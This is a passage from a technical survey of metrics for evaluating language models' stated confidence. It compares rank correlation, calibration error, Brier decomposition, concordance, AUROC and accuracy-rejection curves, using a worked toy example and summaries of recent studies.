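Suppose answers 1 to 4 in the running example come from a hard task and answers 5 to 10 from an easy one. Speaker D then states one number per task, so it gives no information about which answers within a task deserve more trust. The pooled Spearman correlation is still 0.85.

Pooling models can do the same, because some models state higher numbers than others whatever the question. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models' average stated confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3. A stated confidence predicted which model it came from far better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues also found a much stronger correlation between averages than between single answers.

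Even data from one model on one task can mix groups. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) examines yes-or-no answers about brain scans and splits the covariance between confidence and correctness into two parts. One part comes from differences within the "yes" answers and within the "no" answers. The other arises when the model gives one of the two answers more confidently and that answer is also right more often in this set of scans. If the right answer is "no" for every scan, every "no" is correct and every "yes" is wrong, so the sign of the correlation depends only on which answer the model gives more confidently.

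Averaging before correlating can produce nearly perfect scores. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models' stated confidence with the balance between tokens typical of correct reasoning, such as "therefore", and tokens typical of incorrect reasoning, such as "wait". They report Spearman correlations between 0.83 and 1.00 for four models. These values and their significance levels are possible only with five or six data points, which suggests that each point is an average over all answers in one confidence class. When they estimated confidence from token probabilities instead, the Pearson correlations were between 0.50 and 0.72.

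The safest remedy is to compute the correlation within each model and task, then average the results. This requires enough answers per group. When Zhang and colleagues checked correlations and other metrics, about 94% to 95% of estimates from 200 answers were within 0.10 of the value from a larger set.

### Two studies that used Spearman

Kumar and colleagues correlated token confidence with the six certainty phrases on five multiple-choice datasets. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 for GPT-4 and from −0.04 to 0.01 for the oldest GPT-3 model they tested. Two small open models also had correlations near zero, but they sometimes failed to choose a phrase, so their results partly reflect trouble with the format.

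*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) followed this use of Spearman in machine translation. It studied translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese by the open models Aya23 and Llama3-70B. Human annotators had already marked the errors. Each model judged its own translations in a separate prompt that did not identify the translator. It did so in five formats: a list of doubtful passages, or a rating of each word or each token, given as either a number or a certainty phrase. The table gives averages over the five languages. F1 combines the share of wrong tokens that a signal flags with the share of flagged tokens that are wrong. Random guessing scored 0.04 for Aya23 and 0.06 for Llama3-70B.

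| Signal | Spearman with token probability: Aya23; Llama3 | F1 for finding errors: Aya23; Llama3 |
|---|---|---|
| List of passages | 0.04; 0.11 | 0.12; 0.14 |
| Number per word | 0.13; 0.16 | 0.13; 0.16 |
| Phrase per word | 0.05; 0.12 | 0.10; 0.17 |
| Number per token | −0.07; 0.08 | 0.12; 0.14 |
| Phrase per token | −0.03; −0.04 | 0.12; 0.11 |
| Token probability | – | 0.12; 0.12 |
| Token entropy | – | 0.13; 0.13 |

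Replacing token probability with entropy changed the average correlations by at most 0.01. Within individual languages, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.19. Stated confidence was thus almost unrelated to the internal signals, although both were about equally good at finding errors.

These results are compatible because both signals are weak. If two signals each correlate at 0.2 with correctness and have nothing else in common, they correlate at only 0.04 with each other. They may also detect different errors, in which case combining them could help.

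Ties account for some of the low scores. Even when asked for any number from 0 to 1, the models used only multiples of 0.1, and Aya23 mostly used multiples of 0.2. Comparing tokens instead of whole words is probably a bigger problem. In one example, a model translated a sentence about ploughing fields with a Russian verb for irrigation, and marked only that word as uncertain. The first of the verb's four tokens had a probability of 0.17, but the other three had about 0.9, because the start of a word largely determines its ending. The Spearman correlation for this sentence is −0.577, although the model found its mistake. Comparing whole words would be fairer.

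Both papers print the shortcut formula, which is wrong for data with so many ties. The shortcut would give −0.375 for the ploughing example, so Marashian and colleagues evidently used the general formula.

### Partial correlation

Item difficulty can make the two scores correlate even within one task. A hard question may lower token confidence and, separately, lead the model to state a lower number because the question looks hard. Partial correlation removes the linear effect of a shared cause. If r is the correlation between statement and signal, and a and b are their correlations with difficulty, the partial correlation is (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). Using Spearman correlations for all three gives a rank version.

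Suppose statement and signal correlate at 0.40, and easiness, measured by how many other models answer correctly, correlates at 0.60 with the statement and 0.50 with the signal. The partial correlation between statement and signal, controlling for easiness, is 0.14, so easiness alone could explain most of the original association.

Whether to control for question difficulty depends on the claim being tested. A hard question may make the model uncertain, and the model may then report that uncertainty. A faithful statement should then partly reflect difficulty, so controlling for it makes the model look less faithful than it is. The plain correlation is the right test of whether the model's statements follow the signal. The partial correlation is better for testing whether those statements contain information about the model that an observer could not guess from the question.

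*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* applies a related idea to internal signals. It predicts stated confidence from token log-probabilities, then adds the model's activations to the regression. It treats the increase in explained variance as the activations' own contribution.

Another control is to change whom the question is about. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked how they would behave, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' actual behavior. This is no evidence of self-knowledge, because asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging what other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35.

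Such a control can detect self-knowledge only where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy across exam subjects is specific to the model, compared with about 97% in some tests of how agents follow policies. On the exam subjects, even a model with perfect self-knowledge would score barely higher than one that relied only on which subjects are generally hard.

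## Comparing values: absolute gaps and calibration error

Rank correlation cannot detect that speaker A understates every answer by 0.30. Metrics that compare values can, but most also give good scores to some models that always state the same number.

### Four metrics and two comparisons

- The mean absolute gap is the average distance between stated confidence and the internal signal, answer by answer.
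- Cross-channel ECE sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin it takes the absolute difference between average stated confidence and the average internal signal. It then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.
- ECE does the same with accuracy in place of the internal signal: ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b.
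- The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The mean absolute gap and cross-channel ECE measure faithfulness to an internal signal. Ordinary ECE and the Brier score compare stated confidence only with correctness. Papers call both "calibration", but the results can differ. Zhang and colleagues used ECE for correctness and Euclidean distance for the internal signal. On their classification tasks, instruction-tuned models had a slightly larger distance than base models (0.271 against 0.241) and a much larger ECE (0.287 against 0.191).

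The table shows the metrics for the running example, with five bins of width 0.2 for both kinds of ECE. A value on the boundary between two bins goes into the upper one. The last column is for a speaker that always states its exact internal confidence.

| Metric | Compared with | A | B | C | Exact speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap | Internal signal | 0.30 | 0.148 | 0.28 | 0 |
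| Cross-channel ECE | Internal signal | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0 |
| ECE | Correctness | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Brier score | Correctness | 0.169 | 0.363 | 0.240 | 0.211 |

B and C each state the same confidence for every answer, yet B looks the most faithful of A, B and C, and C looks perfectly calibrated. B does well because internal confidence is at least 0.85 on seven of the ten answers, so a constant high stated confidence is usually close to it. Weighting the gaps by confidence level, as cMFG does, reduces this advantage.

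A constant chosen to suit the metric can do even better. Always stating the median internal confidence, 0.91, gives a mean absolute gap of 0.14. Always stating the mean, 0.82, gives a cross-channel ECE of zero. A study should therefore report the best constant's score on each metric next to the model's.

The exact speaker does worse than A on both correctness metrics because the internal signal is overconfident, and A's understatement happens to offset some of that overconfidence. Training a model to lower its ECE or Brier score could therefore make its statements less faithful.

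### When errors cancel

B overstates internal confidence on seven answers, by a total of 1.39, and understates it on three, by a total of 0.09. The mean absolute gap adds the two totals, giving 1.48/10 = 0.148. All of B's answers share one bin, so cross-channel ECE subtracts the smaller total from the larger, giving 1.30/10 = 0.13. C overstates two answers by a total of 0.30 and understates eight by 2.50, so its mean absolute gap is 0.28 and its cross-channel ECE is 0.22. A's errors all have the same sign, so nothing cancels and its two values are equal. Cross-channel ECE never exceeds the mean absolute gap, because cancellation can only lower it.

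With token confidence, which has no sampling error, this cancellation only hides information, and the mean absolute gap is the better choice. Sampling consistency does have sampling error. If 70% of a model's possible answers agree with the one it gave, the share that agree in ten samples will differ from 0.70 by 0.11 on average. A model that correctly states 0.70 every time would then have a mean absolute gap of 0.11, but over many such answers the sampling errors cancel and cross-channel ECE falls towards zero. A study that uses sampling consistency should report both metrics.

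ECE against correctness needs some form of grouping, because a single outcome is only 0 or 1.

### Splitting the Brier score

If we group answers by stated confidence, the Brier score equals calibration − resolution + uncertainty. Calibration is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when different stated values go with different success rates. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), which is 0.24 in the example regardless of the confidence the speaker states.

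B's score is 0.1225 − 0 + 0.24 and C's is 0 − 0 + 0.24, since both have zero resolution. A never repeats a value, so splitting its score requires bins. The same five bins give 0.027 − 0.107 + 0.24 = 0.160, and differences within the bins account for the remaining 0.009. A has the best Brier score despite its imperfect calibration because its statements help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

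Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use a two-part version, in which a single "sharpness" term combines resolution and uncertainty.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models. A constant speaker that is right 95% of the time and states 0.95 scores 0.048, far better than A's score, although its stated confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Reporting the three terms separately avoids this confusion.

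### Concordance and the Bland–Altman plot

The concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, combines order and value. For stated confidence and the internal signal, it is

2 × covariance / (variance of one + variance of the other + squared difference of means).

The concordance correlation coefficient equals 1 only when the two numbers match on every answer. Speaker A has the same variance as the internal signal, 0.0408, and a mean 0.30 lower, so its coefficient is 0.0816/(0.0816 + 0.09) = 0.48. Both constant speakers have zero covariance and score 0. This is an advantage over Pearson's r, which is undefined for them, and over the mean absolute gap, which ranks B above A.

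But a coefficient of 0.48 doesn't show what is wrong. A speaker whose statements have the right average but move only a quarter as far as the internal signal would score 0.47. So would one with the right average and spread but a Pearson correlation of 0.47. Adding 0.30 to every statement fixes A, and stretching the scale fixes the speaker whose statements move too little, but no rescaling removes random scatter. The coefficient also depends on the range of the data, as Pearson's r does. If the internal signal had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.20, A would score 0.05 with the same constant understatement of 0.30.

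A Bland–Altman plot shows what kind of error is present. For each answer, it plots stated confidence minus the internal signal against the average of the two. It also marks the mean difference and the "limits of agreement", which are 1.96 standard deviations above and below the mean. About 95% of the differences fall between these limits if they are roughly normal and have no trend.

A's ten points form a flat line at −0.30, so its error is constant. B's mean difference is only +0.13, but its limits are −0.29 and +0.55, and its points fall on a steep downward line because it overstates its confidence mainly on answers where its internal confidence is low. Any model that always states the same confidence produces a line with a slope of exactly −2. A model that uses five confidence values produces five parallel lines, so the plot also shows how few values a model uses.

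### Bins, sample size and estimators

The choice of bins can change ECE even when the answers stay the same. A's ECE is 0.08 with one bin, 0.14 with five bins of equal width and 0.25 with ten. With five bins of equal mass (two answers each), it is 0.20. B and C score 0.35 and 0.00 throughout, since each always states the same value. Finer bins can make an informative speaker look worse relative to a constant one.

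Wide bins hide miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Kumar, Liang and Ma prove that, with unlimited data, binning never makes the calibration error look larger than it is. When they tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 images, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

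With limited data, narrow bins add chance error. If a model states 0.70 for ten answers and has a 70% chance of getting each one right, accuracy in that bin will still differ from 0.70 by 0.11 on average. ECE ignores the direction of these differences, so they don't cancel across bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration was known. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, where any deviation counts as error. Bins of equal mass gave less bias than bins of equal width, because confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale and leave the lower equal-width bins almost empty.

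They also propose choosing the number of bins by adding equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They tested this rule by comparing three recalibration methods on each of ten image classifiers. The rule agreed with a fitted estimate of the true error about which method was best in seven cases, and standard ECE agreed in three. The rule assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which is less safe for a language model's stated confidence than for an image classifier's scores. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper bounds on the bias for both kinds of bin and the number of bins that minimizes it.

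No choice of bins makes up for a small sample. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a miscalibration of 2% required more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%. They used a squared version of calibration error, so these figures are only a rough guide for ordinary ECE. Even so, a difference of 0.02 between two models on 200 questions is very weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

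ECE can also jump when confidence barely changes. Suppose a model states 0.50 confidence for every answer and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. If it stated 0.499 for the right answers and 0.501 for the wrong ones, ECE would still be zero with five equal-width bins, but about 0.50 with ten, because a bin edge at 0.50 would separate the two groups. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) avoids such jumps by replacing the bins with a weighted average of the differences between outcome and confidence. It computes this average at each confidence level, giving more weight to answers with similar confidence, and then averages the absolute results over the answers. An algorithm sets the width of the weighting, so the user has nothing to tune. In the example, the opposite errors at 0.499 and 0.501 nearly cancel, so smooth ECE stays close to zero.

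A smooth ECE of 0.05 also means that randomized adjustments averaging no more than 0.05 could make the scores perfectly calibrated. Binned ECE doesn't guarantee this, and *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to it, which would raise A's five-bin score from 0.14 to 0.34. But smooth ECE would still be zero for C, and *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that the diagram that accompanies smooth ECE does not show sharpness. The name is also ambiguous, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists two different metrics called smooth ECE and a third called smooth calibration error.

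Models tend to use only a few values when they state their confidence, so a researcher with enough data can often use a simpler solution and give each value its own bin. This removes the arbitrary bin edges and the cancellation between different values. Equal-mass bins work badly here because they may have to split answers with identical confidence.

The estimator matters most when the differences are small. In Kim and Kang's comparison, where they were large, it hardly mattered.

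### Finding a common scale

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if both use the same units. Semantic entropy has no fixed upper limit. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports values above 100 for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, while other uncertainty measures for the same model never exceed 1. A probe's raw score can be any number, and doubling all its weights doubles the score without changing what the probe detects.

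Researchers who want a value-based metric therefore convert the signal to a scale from 0 to 1, as *BaseCal* (2026) does with semantic entropy before computing ECE. Many conversions are possible. *CaliDist* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of different answers and subtracts the result from 1. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a function that equals 1 at zero entropy and decays smoothly towards 0. The table applies three conversions to the earlier example, in which seven of ten samples gave 1961 as the year of Obama's birth. H is the entropy, and e^−H is one such decaying function.

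| Conversion | Other three samples agree | Other three samples all differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − H / log(number of different answers) | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 1 − H / log(number of samples) | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| e^−H | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Sampling consistency, for comparison | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A model that states a confidence of 0.70 would look almost perfectly faithful or badly overconfident, depending on the conversion. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of different answers gives the more scattered samples higher confidence. It is also undefined when all samples agree, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

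Some conversions are fitted to data. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, note that any real-valued score can rank answers but calibration metrics need probabilities, so they compare several fitted conversions and apply the best one. The resulting ECE depends on both the signal and the conversion, and the conversion can change it greatly. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) reports that Gemma3-1B, a small open model, got 25.5% of a set of school science questions right, and that its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to the probability of being correct, cut the ECE to 0.030. Because the curve was strictly increasing, it kept the answers in the same order, and the AUROC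 stayed at 0.516, barely better than chance.

The result also depends on the form of the curve. Temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number instead of Platt scaling's two, reduced the same model's ECE only to 0.262. It can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so it can't calibrate a model that always states a confidence above 0.5 and is usually wrong.

Conversions that treat each question separately can change the order of the confidences as well. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, had models list possible answers with a confidence for each, then divided each question's confidences by their sum. On open-ended questions, this cut GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.175 to 0.125 but lowered its AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674.

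Fitting a conversion to correctness also causes a problem for studies of faithfulness, because the converted signal becomes an estimate of whether the answer is right. In the running example, subtracting 0.22 from every internal confidence makes the average confidence equal the accuracy. Measured against this corrected signal, A's mean absolute gap is 0.08 and the exact speaker's is 0.22, so the comparison favours A even though A misreports the original signal. Someone testing faithfulness should choose a signal that is already a probability or a share, or choose several conversions before looking at correctness and report results under each.

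Another option is to stop comparing values, as Zhang and colleagues did with semantic entropy. Huang and colleagues propose rank-calibration, which tests whether answers with higher uncertainty are worse on average. It compares each uncertainty level's percentile with the percentile of the answer quality expected at that level, so it works on any scale. However, it tests the signal against answer quality, not against what the model states.

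### Good calibration without useful confidence

Small models can behave like speaker C. Shen tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both sets. On the science questions, ECE fell from 0.497 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.023 for the largest, while accuracy rose from 33.7% to 91.8%. The larger models looked better calibrated mainly because their accuracy had risen to match a nearly fixed confidence level. Gemma3-12B had an ECE of 0.068 on these questions, but an AUROC of only 0.509.

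Shen also looked for a confidence threshold above which each model could answer without human review. The threshold had to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 20%. Even after Platt scaling, only three of the 22 pairings of model and question set had such a threshold, and none had one when the limit was 10%. Low accuracy and small calibration sets of 200 questions explain some of these failures, so not every failure shows that the confidence scores were uninformative. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on a harder exam benchmark and similarly found that good calibration did not ensure that a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

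Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, argue that confidence should also respond correctly to changes in language. They tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models, with 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. Robustness measures whether confidence stays the same when the prompt's wording changes but the answer does not. Stability measures whether it stays the same across sampled answers with the same meaning. Both equal one minus the average standard deviation of the confidence scores. Sensitivity measures how much more these scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

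A simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers each shows why they added these tests. An estimator that always gave 0.5 had an ECE of zero, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another based its values only on how hard each question was. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, yet its sensitivity was zero, because its values separated easy questions from hard ones but were the same for right and wrong answers to the same question.

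The real estimators were mostly robust and stable but not sensitive. These are averages over the eleven models on SciQ:

| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Probe on the question only | 0.06 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe on the end of the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.18 |

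The probe that reads only the question has the lowest ECE of these four, although it gives every answer to a question the same confidence. The probe that reads the end of the answer has a higher ECE but separates right answers from wrong ones better.

The new metrics also need baselines. An estimator that always gives the same confidence gets a perfect 1.00 for robustness and stability. Sensitivity does not depend on which answer is right, so an estimator that gives more confidence to the wrong answer can score as well as one that favours the right one. In the simulation, an estimator that randomly gave 0 or 1, with odds set by the question's difficulty, had a sensitivity of 0.18. The model's own probability that its answer is true got the same score on SciQ.

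## Measuring separation: AUROC and its relatives

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A model that always states the same confidence therefore scores 0.5, which is chance level, though its calibration error can be low if that confidence matches its accuracy.

The ten-answer example has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Speaker A ranks wrong answers 1 and 2 below all six correct answers, wrong answer 4 below five of them and wrong answer 7 below three. It therefore orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. B and C tie every pair and score 0.50. Speaker D, which states 0.80 for the first four answers and 0.95 for the rest, gets 15 pairs right, ties eight and reverses one, so its AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

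AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every confidence threshold, this curve plots the share of correct answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. D has only one usable threshold. Its user can accept all ten answers, with an accuracy of 60%, or only the six at 0.95, with an accuracy of 83%. A's user can choose among nine thresholds, including one that keeps only answers 8 to 10, which are all correct. The 0.04 difference between the two AUROCs barely reflects this wider choice.

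### A yes-or-no target

AUROC requires a target that divides the answers into two groups. The usual target is correctness, so studies that report an AUROC normally compare confidence with the facts, not with the internal signal.

Two signals can have the same AUROC for correctness and still rank the answers very differently. Suppose speaker E ranks the ten answers, from least to most confident, as 7, 4, 10, 2, 9, 8, 1, 6, 5, 3. E also gets 20 of the 24 pairs right, so its AUROC equals A's. But E's Spearman correlation with the internal signal is −0.32, while A's is 1.00. Equal AUROCs for stated confidence and token confidence are no evidence that the two agree.

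A researcher could turn the internal signal into a yes-or-no target by splitting it into "high" and "low", but the score depends on where the split falls. D scores 1.00 if the split is between answers 4 and 5, and 0.79 if it is between answers 7 and 8. A better target is something about the model that is already yes or no, such as whether it stands by its answer.

### Predicting correctness or the model's own choice

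*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used a target of this kind. A model first answered a multiple-choice question and rated its confidence, either on a scale of ten phrases or as a number from 0 to 100. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, which meant showing it to a fictitious user, or to abstain by saying "I don't know". The earlier prompts did not mention this choice. Four models without step-by-step reasoning each answered two sets of questions, giving eight pairings of model and question set.

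For each confidence signal, Kumaran computed one AUROC for predicting the choice and another for predicting correctness on the same answers. The gap is the choice AUROC minus the correctness AUROC.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, phrases | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, numbers | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token confidence | 0.62–0.80 | +0.018 |

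The median for numbers leaves out one pairing in which over 98% of the ratings were 100.

Which signal looks better depends on what is being predicted. In regressions that used all three signals, token confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in correctness, and the stated ratings added a median of 2%. For the choice to commit or abstain, the stronger of the two stated ratings accounted for a median of 34% on its own, and token confidence accounted for 11%.

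The gap could also arise simply because a graded score usually predicts a decision made from that score better than it predicts an outcome in the world. Suppose speaker A's model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 0.50, as it would on answers 1 to 3. Stated confidence then predicts whether the model abstains perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83. The gap is 0.17, even though A's statements contain nothing except the internal signal.

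To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict linearly, and examined what was left. For the phrase ratings, the remainder still predicted the choice in all eight pairings, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the choice (0.63).

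So stated confidence and the later choice share something that token confidence doesn't capture and that is unrelated to correctness. Kumaran interprets this as readiness to commit. But the same pattern would arise if the model made a single, imperfect estimate of its chance of being right and used it for both the rating and the choice. Errors in that estimate would affect both, so the residual would predict the choice but not correctness. The residual analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations.

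The gap also appeared in four reasoning models on four benchmarks, where it was positive in 15 of 16 pairings, with a median of +0.16. In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. Whichever interpretation is right, using only correctness as the target would have made stated confidence look like a poor signal and hidden how well it predicts what the model does next.

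### Scores with few distinct values

A system can withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. The accuracy-rejection curve shows the effect of varying that threshold by plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. AUARC is the area under this curve. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the system rejects every answer.

When many answers have the same confidence, the curve has only a few real points, and AUARC depends on how the software interpolates between them. D's curve has real points at 0% rejected (accuracy 0.60) and 40% rejected (0.83). A straight line between them implies an accuracy of 0.72 at 20% rejected. But D's four least confident answers are tied, so no threshold rejects just two of them, and rejecting two at random would give an accuracy of about 0.69. A stepwise curve stays at 0.60 until 40% are rejected.

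| Speaker | AUROC | Usable thresholds | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.79 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With straight lines, D scores slightly higher than A, and the constant speakers score 0.80 because the line rises from their accuracy of 0.60 to the conventional 1. With steps, the constant speakers score 0.60, which is their accuracy. Steps score D a little low, since breaking its ties at random would give about 0.77, but that is still below A's score.

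The same reversal happens with real models. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares five confidence signals from Qwen3-32B on four text classification datasets. The table shows averages over the datasets and includes a sixth signal, proposed in the paper.

| Signal | AUROC | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps |
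|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency, four samples | 0.573 | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, best of two guesses | 0.689 | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.678 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token confidence | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | – | 0.736 |

Sampling consistency drops from first to last of the five when the curve is drawn with steps instead of straight lines. With only four samples, it can take very few values, so most of its straight-line score comes from points on the curve that no real threshold produces. Token confidence has almost no ties, so its score stays the same.

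Stated confidence scores higher than token confidence on AUROC (0.661 to 0.623) but lower on stepwise AUARC (0.713 to 0.723), probably partly because AUROC gives half credit for ties and the stepwise curve gives none. AUARC also depends on accuracy, which can change when the prompt requests a confidence rating, so it does not compare the confidence signals alone.

On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight distinct confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the 23.6% of answers with the lowest confidence left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. A user who wanted 98% had to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

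Merdjanovska and colleagues propose replacing each digit of the stated number with an average over all ten digits, weighted by the model's probability for each. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, it contributes 87 instead of 90. This produced at least 630 distinct values on every dataset, and on SST-2 the user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of examples. The method is useful for setting thresholds, but it mixes the stated number with an internal signal, so a study of faithfulness should use the number that the reader sees.

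### Confidence stuck near the top

If almost every answer has the same high confidence, the few exceptions can determine AUROC. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven models 524 trivia questions and told them to state their confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher. AUROC was still above chance in every model, ranging from 0.527 to 0.683.

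In six of the seven models, only about 3% to 13% of the answers had a confidence below 95, and Cacioli attributes these models' AUROC to those answers. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and states 100% confidence for all but five answers, all of them wrong, its AUROC is 0.56. With 13 such answers, it is 0.66. Differences between 95 and 100 may also have contributed, because the study counted both as the ceiling.

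Such a signal can flag a few errors, but it can't rank the other answers. A researcher should therefore report how many pairs are tied, or at least the share of answers with the most common value, next to the AUROC.

Cacioli also applied a screen that rejects a model's confidence if, for example, more than 95% of the stated values fall on the same side of 50, and all seven models failed it. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) tested the screen on 20 models and found a mean AUROC of 0.624 for those that passed and 0.357 for those that clearly failed. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1 raised the second mean to 0.520, so that model's AUROC must have been far below 0.5. An AUROC near zero means the order is almost perfectly reversed. Before calling such a signal uninformative, a researcher should check whether the model or the scoring code reversed the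 scale.

The saturation result comes from small models answering trivia questions under one short prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. Richer prompts might produce more varied confidence, but changing the format may not help. When Cacioli offered ten phrases instead of a percentage, the new prompt disrupted the answers of five of the seven models, and their accuracy fell below 5%.

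### Difficulty and accuracy

The same models can have very different AUROCs on different subjects. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, found that the stated confidence of three reasoning models had an average AUROC of 0.57 on law questions and 0.79 on engineering questions. The difference does not necessarily mean the models monitor themselves better in engineering.

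One reason is that mixing easy and hard questions can raise AUROC, just as pooling tasks can raise a rank correlation. If answers 1 to 4 in the running example again come from a hard task and the rest from an easy one, only eight of the 24 pairs compare answers from the same task. A gets five of these eight right, for an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.83 over all pairs. D ties all eight, so its AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.50.

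In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) made this distinction for an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps. He trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to state, at every step, the probability that its current attempt would succeed. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The table compares results from the first three steps before training and after each of four versions of the training.

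| Comparison | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt with any failed one | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks, using mean confidence per task | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

All four versions improved significantly on the untrained agent in the first row, one did in the second, and none did in the third. Training seems to have helped the agent recognise which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. But in TextWorld, another text game, the within-task score rose by 0.070 over the first three steps.

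When an agent states its confidence at each step, the AUROC also needs to be compared with a baseline that tracks time. In recorded ALFWorld games, Hathidara predicted success with an AUROC of 0.787 using only the step number and output length, compared with 0.681 for the trained model's stated confidence.

Accuracy does not itself affect AUROC, because discarding correct answers at random leaves the expected AUROC unchanged. However, AUROC does depend on which questions the model gets wrong. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) studied token confidence on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Across seven models, the average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was about half as high. Randomly discarding correct English answers until the accuracies matched left the AUROC gap almost unchanged. Matching accuracies by keeping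 only the hardest English questions brought the gap close to zero. On the hardest tenth of English questions, AUROC was only 0.54.

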